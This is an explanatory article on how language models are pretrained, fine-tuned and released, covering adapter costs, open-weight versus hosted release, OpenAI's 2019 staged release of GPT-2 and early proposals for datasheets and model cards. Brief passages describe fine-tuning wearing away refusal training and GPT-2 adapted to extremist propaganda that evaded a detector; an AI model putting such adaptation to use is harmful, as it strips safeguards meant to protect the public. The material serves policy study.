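# Pretraining, fine-tuning and the pressure to release language models without documentation or safeguards

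## How pretraining, fine-tuning and release work

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which fragment of text is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Developers usually train a model in two phases, pretraining and then fine-tuning. Pretraining uses a very large body of general text and usually accounts for most of the cost. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples to fit the model to a task or a way of behaving. Any number of derivative models can be built from one pretrained model, or base model, and the downstream developers who build them often have no connection with the organisation that paid for pretraining.

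A decision to release a model can shape thousands of later products, most of which the original developer will never see. Testing a model, documenting it and building safeguards against harmful use all take time, while competitors keep releasing models. Whether competition has led developers to skimp on that work is disputed. The answer depends partly on how much outsiders can change a finished model, what those changes cost, and whether the developer can reverse a release.

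### From predicting text to answering questions

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts, programming conventions and ways of reasoning, along with the errors and prejudices of the people who wrote the text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually full account of the process. It describes a first run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a second of 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and a short third run on long documents.

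A base model continues text, whether or not that helps the user. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it carried on as a web page might, with a second question about socks and a series of mock-mystical answers. The example comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes the procedure that turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT.

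The researchers began with instruction tuning, using about 13,000 prompts to train GPT-3 to predict good answers written by a team of about 40 contractors. Next came training on human preferences. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. In the last step, InstructGPT wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time (a parameter here means one weight). They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. These results are strong evidence of usefulness but weaker evidence of safety, since the models still followed harmful instructions in most cases, and the preferences came from a small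 group of contractors who agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Later developers have kept the same overall process but changed some of its steps. Ettinger and colleagues added reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running the code the model wrote. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several domains, such as mathematics and coding, and then merged their skills into one model by distillation, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

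Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest form, the teacher answers many prompts and the student learns to predict the answers, so anyone who can collect the teacher's text can attempt it without having the teacher's weights. DeepSeek used a richer form, in which the student writes its own text and training moves its probabilities closer to the teachers'. Developers often distil a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run.

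How much does any of this later training add? One long-standing view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly selects a style and format. The claim was too vague to test properly until Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave it a measure. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a chosen score δ:

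C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, so the researchers built programs containing compressed examples, small weight changes or prompts, and used the programs' length as an upper limit. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, enabled models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to perform strongly on some of the tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and instruction following.

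Critics of the hypothesis had pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving through extensive fine-tuning, and the same experiments partly support them. Base models often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, whereas models that had already gone through post-training (the developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) needed far shorter ones. Post-training therefore matters, mainly because it makes the abilities that pretraining has made possible easier to use. It is a poor way to teach new facts. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which forcing knowledge into a model at this stage led it to make up more answers. If this picture is right, publishing a base model releases most of the abilities that its derivatives will have.

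### Why adaptation is cheap

A simple rule gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When a model processes one token, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change takes about four more. The estimate leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, but this work is a fairly small share of the total if the text is shorter than about 12 times the model's internal width, or roughly 49,000 tokens for a width of 4,096.

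*Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) lists the smallest model in Llama 2, a family that Meta released in 2023, as having 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of pretraining text. A downstream developer might then fine-tune it on 50 million tokens, such as 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each.

- Pretraining: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations

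The fine-tuning job is 40,000 times smaller. If pretraining took 1,000 processors a month, fine-tuning at the same efficiency would take one processor about 18 hours. The gap tends to widen as pretraining grows, because a downstream developer doesn't necessarily need more examples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters, the rule gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining, more than a hundred times the Llama 2 figure.

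Operations are only part of the cost, since ordinary fine-tuning also needs memory to keep track of changes to every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, removed most of that burden. Their method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. With an adapter of rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model until training changes it. On GPT-3, the method cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would need about 354 gigabytes, including the base model,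 compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

The saving in computation is much smaller, and accounts of adapters sometimes fail to distinguish the two savings. The frozen weights are still used in every calculation, so the computation falls from about six operations per parameter per token to a little over four. Adapters can also need more training steps. In a small comparison in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters needed 0.85 to 0.95 times as much computation to reach the same level with adapters as with full fine-tuning.

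Adapters seem to lose little quality compared with full fine-tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the two methods on nine models and four sets of customer data, with 5,000 examples per run. Full fine-tuning did at least as well in all 72 matched comparisons, but adapters recovered a median 98% of its improvement. All three authors work for Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers, and their adapters were larger than the one in the calculation above, with 3% to 13% of the model's parameters. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fall short once the data exceed what the adapter can store. In reinforcement learning, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' explanation is that a right-or-wrong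 verdict on a whole answer carries only about one bit of information. At that rate, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each yield about 320,000 bits, while even the smallest adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters.

The share of computation that goes to training after pretraining varies widely. It was small for InstructGPT, where Ouyang and colleagues put instruction tuning at 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computation) and the reinforcement learning run at 60, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. It was smaller still for DeepSeek's 2024 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts post-training at 5,000 of 2.788 million processor-hours, although the model drew some of its reasoning ability by distillation from a separate line of models. For Olmo 3, post-training took about 9 of 56 days on a cluster whose use would have cost $2.75 million at market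 rates. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best use of a fixed budget gives reinforcement learning 20% of the computation for a model of 50 million parameters and 28% for one of 680 million. Those models are tiny, and the trend may not hold at full scale. Even so, a leading developer's post-training can now be a large project, and the factor of 40,000 applies to a downstream developer who starts from somebody else's finished model.

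A model's size also limits who can run and fine-tune it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculate that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, takes at least eight high-end processors costing about $200,000 together, and that fine-tuning it in full takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. Developers can rent such machines by the hour, and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer. Small and medium-sized models are therefore the easiest to adapt cheaply, while adapting the largest ones still takes some money and skill.

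### What a developer can release, and what it can take back

There are many degrees of access to a model between full secrecy and full publication. A release may contain the weights, the code that runs the model, the code that trained it, the training data, and documentation such as a model card (a short structured description of the model's uses and limits). It may also contain none of these. With hosted access, users send requests to the developer's servers through an application or a programming interface (API), and the weights stay private. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model on those servers.

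An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, which requires the complete weights, the tool that splits text into tokens, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Someone with these parts can inspect and alter the model's internal calculations, but cannot see its training data or repeat its training.

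That gap is one reason why "open-weight" does not mean "open source", though press coverage and company announcements often treat them as the same. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definitions, expects an open-source AI system to come with detailed information about its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied it. The other reason is licensing. Open-source licences cannot exclude particular fields of use, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that Meta, for example, attaches restrictive conditions to its Llama models and publishes no training code. A model can also have a permissive licence while its training data remains secret. Olmo 3 is an example of a complete release. Its makers published the weights, the data for every stage, the training code, intermediate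 versions and training logs.

For managing risk, the more important distinction is between hosting a model and publishing its weights. A host can filter requests, watch for abuse, cut off a customer, fix a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. This control has a drawback for downstream developers, because a product built on a hosted model can change or stop working when the host changes or withdraws the model. Someone who runs downloaded weights can keep the same version for as long as they like.

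For the same reason, a developer cannot recall published weights. A platform such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can delete its copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real obstacle for casual misusers, but copies remain on private machines and other sites. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date but can never take them back. A developer in doubt therefore has a reason to start with hosted access, which keeps both options open. Withdrawing a hosted model ends further use of it, but users keep the text they have already collected, including text for distillation.

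### What derivative models inherit and lose

Developers build derivative models to reuse a base model's abilities, but these models also start with the base model's biases, which fine-tuning may leave largely in place. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it showed no significant improvement on two standard tests of social bias. Derivative models also inherit weaknesses to adversarial attack. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products rely on a few base models, one flaw can make them all fail in the same way, and each downstream developer has to install the fix separately.

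Problems in the training data are harder to notice. *OLMo* (2024) notes in a footnote that Meta reported that Llama 2's pretraining data contained questions from MMLU, a widely used test for language models. A model built on Llama 2 may score well on MMLU partly for that reason, even if its own developer never trained it on the questions. Meta disclosed the problem, but when the developer of a base model keeps the data secret, people who build on the model can misread their own results. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments in which reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards raised test scores as much as learning with correct rewards, apparently because the base model's training data had already included the test material.

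A model's safeguards are less durable than its abilities. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can wear that training away, even when the data is harmless and the downstream developer means well.

Documentation can also be lost, because it isn't stored in the weights. Developers have to record which base model a derivative came from, what data went into it and which other models supplied that data. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and describes a "hidden heritage", in which developers rarely disclose in any standard form that they trained on another model's outputs. Users therefore can't tell whether a model's refusals or faults came from that other model. A distilled model gets its weights from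 one model and its behaviour from another. DeepSeek's distilled models, for instance, are covered both by DeepSeek's permissive licence and by the licences of the base models it used as students. A downstream developer who knows about only one of the source models may miss obligations as well as risks.

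## The first shared models and the staged release of GPT-2, 2018–2019

### How adapting a shared model became standard

Before 2018, a developer who wanted a program to sort reviews or answer questions usually trained almost all of it from scratch, on examples that people had labelled with the right answer. Developers often started with ready-made numerical representations of words, but these supplied only the model's first layer. Researchers in image recognition already had a better method, which was to fine-tune a model that had learned from a large general collection of pictures. Attempts to do the same with language had mostly disappointed. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, argued that the idea was sound but that ordinary fine-tuning made models memorise small datasets or lose what they had learned in pretraining.

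Their method, ULMFiT, starts with pretraining on 103 million words of Wikipedia. The developer then trains the model further on text from the target task, such as film reviews, and finally trains it to assign labels. To help the model keep what it had already learned, Howard and Ruder changed the lower layers more slowly than the upper ones, and in the last stage they unfroze the layers one at a time from the top. With 100 labelled film reviews, ULMFiT matched a model trained from scratch on 1,000. When Howard and Ruder also trained it on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled ones. On most of the six standard datasets, it cut the best previous error rate by 18% to 24%. The benefit was greatest for small and medium-sized datasets, which Howard and Ruder noted are the most common in commercial work.

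In June 2018 OpenAI applied the approach to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most later language models. Its model, GPT, was pretrained on a few thousand books and then needed very little alteration for each task. It beat the best earlier results on 12 of the 15 measures OpenAI listed. On a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short story, the score rose from 77.6% to 86.5%. Pretraining took a month on eight graphics processors, or 0.96 petaflop/s-days of computation, roughly 1/3,800 of what GPT-3 needed two years later. This was expensive by the standards of the time, and OpenAI gave that as a reason for publishing the model, so that others could skip the pretraining.

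Google's BERT, which followed in October, showed how much more computation pretraining took than fine-tuning. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens in each text, hid most of them, and trained the model to guess them from the words on both sides. The larger version, with 340 million parameters, scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, where GPT had scored 72.8. Its pretraining took four days on 16 Cloud TPUs (Google's rentable AI processors, with four chips each), or 1,536 device-hours. Starting from the finished model, anyone could reproduce any result in the paper in an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU. This comparison slightly understates the computation needed for fine-tuning, since on small datasets the larger model sometimes trained badly and the researchers had to run it several times and keep the best attempt.

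Google posted BERT's code and weights on 2 November 2018. In *Open Sourcing BERT*, Devlin and Chang (2018) expected that most researchers who used BERT would never need to pretrain their own model. The announcement covers accuracy, speed and how to get started, but does not mention misuse. By contrast, OpenAI's post on GPT, which also announced the model's release, listed biases learned from text and brittle behaviour among the drawbacks.

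Both companies were following normal practice. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, draws on interviews with 42 members of the field between 2019 and 2021. Researchers expected one another to post the code and the model along with the paper, so that others could check the results and build on them. Shevlane wrote that models left the laboratory with a kind of "diplomatic immunity": the field treated them as scientific findings, although anyone could download and use them.

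### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI departed from that custom. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. It had more than ten times as many parameters and as much training data as GPT. On subjects that its training text covered well, about half its attempts at writing were reasonable, and some stayed coherent for a page or more. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions to a modest standard without fine-tuning. OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest of the model's four versions and the code for running it, but withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the dataset.

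The announcement named four dangers: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing. Fine-tuning added to the concern, since OpenAI had already fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could generate new ones by star rating and product category. OpenAI described its release decision as an experiment, said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit the number of organisations able to do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what it should publish.

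OpenAI set no schedule for releasing the rest and promised only to discuss its strategy publicly in six months. In May, it adopted the plan that people now remember, which it called staged release. It would publish a family of models gradually, from weaker to stronger, and study the effects after each step. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the process, set out the sequence, and the technology news site Synced (2019) covered the last step the day it happened. OpenAI's early posts gave slightly different sizes for the three smaller models.

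| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for producing text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector, part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

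When OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model in May, it judged the model riskier than the smallest version but much less risky than the largest. It added that many groups could already train something as good. Later writers call this an assessment of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could do anyway. By this reasoning, each release becomes easier to justify as more competitors catch up.

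### What OpenAI and its partners measured

There was little point in holding back the larger GPT-2 models unless they were better at deceiving people. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested this with fake news. In their early surveys, a person chose the most readable few of 20 machine-written continuations of a *New York Times* article. Readers found the chosen articles credible about 66% of the time when they came from the 355-million-parameter model and about 75% of the time when they came from the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article.

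A follow-up removed the human editor. OpenAI used each of the three larger models to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A script then stripped out advertisements and other debris. For each model, 200 online respondents each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the ratings and rescaled them to run from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the model with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for 774 million and 6.91 for 1.5 billion. Only the first increase was statistically significant. In its November announcement, OpenAI said the small second increase made it more inclined to release the full model.

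One news story is weak evidence for that conclusion. Kreps and McCain presumed that a larger sample would make the second difference significant. The best outputs, which matter to a propagandist who can choose among them, also improved more than the average. Of the 200 readers, 19 gave the largest model's story full marks on all three questions, against 14 for the next size down. The high scores for every model are not reassuring either. Many respondents noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible, and none wrote that a machine might be the author. In August, after one group of readers judged selected GPT-2 articles credible 72% of the time and real ones 83%, OpenAI had concluded that such results should make it more cautious.

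One possible defence was to detect generated text. Solaiman and colleagues first tried a simple classifier based on which words and word pairs occur in a text. It identified the smallest model's unrestricted output with 88% accuracy and the largest model's with 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was higher when GPT-2 chose each word from its 40 most likely candidates, reaching 93% even for the largest model. The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, as a detector and reached about 95% on the largest model's text. That figure applied to long passages and to methods of choosing words that were included in the detector's training. Detectors trained on one method sometimes did no better than chance on another.

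Even a detector that is 95% accurate would mostly flag posts written by people if machine-written posts were rare. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 9,500 of the machine's posts and 49,500 written by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be false positives. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and it recommended combining detectors with human judgment and with data about accounts and posting patterns.

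Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts. The adapted models produced propaganda that largely kept to each ideology, and in a small test an existing detector recognised much less of it than of ordinary GPT-2 text. An extremist group could therefore adapt a published language model instead of training its own.

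OpenAI released the full model anyway, largely because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff had monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. The people they found discussing misuse mostly had little technical skill, and none were writing the code for it. The discussion had died down by May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such monitoring can't detect skilled criminals or governments, and that several governments had experimented with the model. The public also had only the smaller versions during this period, so no amount of monitoring could show whether people would abuse the full one.

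The researchers also looked for social biases, reading at least 100 outputs for each prompt. GPT-2 tended to describe "the criminal" as a man, for example, and to connect "God" with Christianity. They found no significant difference between the two largest models in bias over gender, race or religion. OpenAI summarised these findings in a model card that it published with the weights.

### How long the withholding lasted

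One day after the February announcement, Jeremy Howard, co-inventor of ULMFiT, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) how much it would cost to copy the model. The first GPT had trained for a month on eight processors, so a model ten times larger would need about 80 for a month. Eight could be rented for roughly $5,300 a month, making the total a little over $50,000, or perhaps double that with trial and error. Howard expected the first successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

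In June 2019, about four months after GPT-2 was announced, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* how he had trained a model of the full size on Google's processors. His copy performed worse than the original. He planned to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He kept the weights to himself, reasoning in an *Addendum* on the model's performance that even a flawed copy might save somebody else much of the computation needed to train a better one.

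Other developers showed similar restraint. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington staged the release of Grover, a comparable model built to generate and detect fake news. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator, and Hugging Face held back some of its internal models. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model.

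A single release ended this later that month, when Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, made at Brown University. The computing was worth about $50,000, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, close to Howard's lower figure. Gokaslan and Cohen, two recent students, wanted to show that the work didn't require an elite laboratory. *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in AVID's database of AI vulnerabilities, infers that a malicious group with similar skills and money could have done the same without telling anyone.

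Withholding the full GPT-2 kept a model of its size off the public internet for a little over six months. For about the last ten weeks before OpenAI released it, the public already had a substitute. Other developers had also released larger models by November, but OpenAI explained that it had kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The six-month delay had depended on the cost of training and the willingness of other capable groups to hold back, neither of which OpenAI controlled. Training costs have since fallen sharply. Willison (2024) reported in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that, by May 2024, anyone could rent a machine and retrain the smallest GPT-2 for $20. GPT-3's far greater size gave OpenAI more time, though other groups eventually reproduced that model too.

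### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Many language researchers were hostile from the start. The machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science, in a tweet that the technology site Packt Hub collected. Another researcher, Mark Riedl, thought the secrecy made good work look more special than it was. Howard partly agreed with them on the technical point, since GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an existing model, but he thought they had missed what mattered. He had been warning about the misuse of language models for some time, but people outside the field took notice only after OpenAI showed what one could do.

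The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticized how it had done so. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement, while academics had to wait, and headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. It had supported its fears with a bullet-point list and no rigorous risk assessment. EFF also rejected OpenAI's use of "responsible disclosure", a computer-security term for when a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it secret until the software's maker has fixed it. No company could issue a fix for convincing fake text, so there was no clear point at which to stop withholding the model.

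Over the following months, OpenAI gave four research partners access to the larger models: Cornell, Middlebury, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. It published the studies and eventually the full model. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research and had to report every four weeks. They also had to submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was tightly limited. Solaiman and colleagues found that each agreement needed detailed negotiation. This would be difficult to do with hundreds of partners.

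Cohen made a more practical objection in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for recognising their own output. Grover's developers had made a similar argument after using Grover to detect its own text with 92% accuracy. OpenAI's experiments are evidence against the claim that a model is the best detector of its own text, because RoBERTa, which doesn't generate text, made a better detector than a GPT-2 of equivalent capacity. Building such a detector requires samples of a model's output, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 per model and sampling setting in May. However, those samples don't help with detecting text from versions that other people have fine-tuned. To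 study those, researchers need access to the model so that they can fine-tune it themselves.

Opinion was still divided in August. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, approved of the gradual process but wondered whether it had needed "all the fanfare". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them where none existed.

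The staged release of GPT-2 is a useful but limited example. It showed that a developer could delay a release, bring in outside researchers and persuade several rivals to be careful, and it gave a rough figure for how long a $50,000 barrier lasts. Nobody can know whether the delay prevented any harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. The episode also didn't test OpenAI's caution much, since OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, had no customers waiting for it and never found anything alarming enough to make it stop. Clark later doubted the timing of such warnings. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, passes on Clark's comparison with financial markets, where a trader can be right about what will happen and still lose money by acting too early. The harder case, a model whose dangers are evident before release, became pressing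 in 2026, when developers again withheld their strongest models.

Staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased versions secure. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI tried a similar approach in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, offering hosted access first, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

OpenAI had designed the test, chosen the partners and judged the results. EFF doubted that any organisation could assess its own work objectively. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report on large pretrained models, proposed instead that a neutral "staged release board" decide who received early access to a model, so that auditors could publish unwelcome findings without fear of losing access.

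## Proposals to document data and models, 2018–2021

When OpenAI published a model card with GPT-2, the idea was only about a year old. Model cards were one of four proposals from 2018 for a standard document to accompany a dataset, a model or an AI service. All four responded to the same problem: a developer could download training data or a finished model in minutes, but often had no way to learn where the data came from, what the model was for, or which people it worked badly for.

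### The four documents

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, made the narrowest proposal, which covered only collections of speech and writing. They suggested that every such dataset carry a "data statement", in which its creators first explain why they chose the texts. The creators also name the language and its variety (English as spoken in Palo Alto, for instance, not just "English") and describe the speakers or writers by age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class. They give similar details about the annotators who labelled the text, because people's backgrounds affect how they read it. The statement also covers the time, place and intended audience, the genre and topic, and the quality of any recordings. If the dataset combines older ones, their statements go in an appendix. Papers that only use the dataset need only include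 a summary of 60 to 100 words.

Bender and Friedman borrowed this reasoning from medicine. A doctor reading about a drug trial needs to know who took part before applying the result to a patient. Their example is a program that rated reviews of Mexican restaurants too low because it had learned word meanings from general web text, where "Mexican" often appeared near negative words. Knowing the source of the text was key to finding the fault.

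*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed documentation for datasets of every kind, based on a practice in electronics. Every electronic component comes with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. An engineer who buys a capacitor needs this information because she didn't make it, and a small imperfection that is harmless in one circuit can matter a great deal in another. A dataset is a similar kind of component, since the people who build with it often didn't collect it.

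The questions in a datasheet fall into seven groups, which follow the life of a dataset:

- Motivation: who created the dataset, why, and with whose money
- Composition: what it contains, including errors, gaps, and sensitive or offensive material
- Collection: how the creators got the data, and whether the people concerned knew and agreed
- Preprocessing: how they cleaned and labelled it, and whether they kept the original
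- Uses: what others have done with it, and what nobody should do with it
- Distribution: licences and other restrictions
- Maintenance: who corrects mistakes, and what happens to old versions

Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were in a separate section, so the researchers moved them into the other sections. They also reworded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

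Model cards apply the same idea to the finished model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that might affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the part on unsuitable uses.

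The most demanding request was to report test results separately for each group, because a good average can hide a failure that affects only some people. Mitchell and colleagues point out that car makers began using crash-test dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drug trials with only male participants had also led to overdoses in women.

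Looking at one characteristic at a time may still miss the problem. In a 1976 lawsuit over discrimination against Black women, the court reasoned that General Motors hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men. A model card should therefore also report results for combinations of characteristics, such as age and gender. Mitchell and colleagues did this for a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

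The fourth proposal, IBM's *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), was to document the whole service that a customer uses, which may combine several models. A service that translates speech, for example, needs one model to recognise words and another to translate them. A FactSheet covers the service's purpose, basic performance, safety (including fairness and how it handles unfamiliar data), security, and lineage (the record of datasets, versions and retraining). The format copies the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer gives its own written assurance that a product meets a standard.

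Arnold and colleagues also compared FactSheets with food labels and with Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient appliances. Buyers of AI services usually know less than sellers, and a standard label helps them compare products without becoming experts. The researchers wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first and expected customers to reward suppliers who provided them.

Machine learning had no standard tests, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged, and this weakens the comparison with older industries. Electronics datasheets rest on international standards for testing components, which close to 20,000 experts help write. Without such standards, two developers could fill in the same model card honestly and still report results that nobody could compare.

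### Documentation debt and two audits

Datasheets are easiest to write during data collection. By 2021, developers were pretraining on large parts of the web and keeping little record of what they had gathered. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) called the result "documentation debt", meaning undocumented datasets that are too large to document afterwards. They proposed that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they can document within that budget. Few developers of large language models could have done this without using far less data.

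The debt also passes to anyone who builds on the data or on a model trained on it, because a downstream developer can't report what the original developer never recorded. Two audits from spring 2021 show how much of the missing information researchers could recover.

Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of free novels from the self-publishing site Smashwords. Developers had trained more than thirty language models on it, including GPT, BERT and many of their successors. Its creators had published a short description and six summary statistics, including a count of 11,038 books. Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different books, 2,930 of which appeared more than once. Romance made up 26% of the collection, compared with 16% of all books listed on Smashwords. The novelists hadn't agreed to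 this use, and over 200 copyright notices in the text expressly prohibited even non-commercial redistribution. At least 406 of the books had since gone on sale.

Bandy and Vincent couldn't establish who had collected the books in BookCorpus, over what period, or whether their copy matched the one Google used for BERT. The creators had stored the text in two forms whose word counts differed by more than 170 million, and empty files explained only part of the gap. The creators had stopped distributing the dataset by then, and Bandy and Vincent obtained their copy through a security flaw in the project's website.

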